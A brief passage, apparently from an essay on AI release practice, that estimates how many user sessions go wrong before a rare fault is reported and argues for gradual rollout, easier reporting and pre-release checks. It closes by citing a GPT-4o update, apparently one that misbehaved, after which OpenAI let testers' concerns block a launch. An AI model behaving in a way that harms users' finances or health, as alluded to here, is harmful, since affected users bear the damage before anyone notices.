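In either case, an average of 20 sessions go wrong before the first report, because only one affected user in 20 complains. The gradual release prevents most of the harm that would otherwise follow while the team looks for the cause. But few teams would wait 40 days before releasing to everyone, so a rare fault could easily reach all users before anyone reports it.

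Making it easier to report a problem reduces the harm in both cases. If 20% of affected users complained, the first report would come after about five spoiled sessions. Even five is too many for a fault that could wipe out someone's savings or damage their health, so the developer has to look for such faults before release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns from hands-on testing block a launch.
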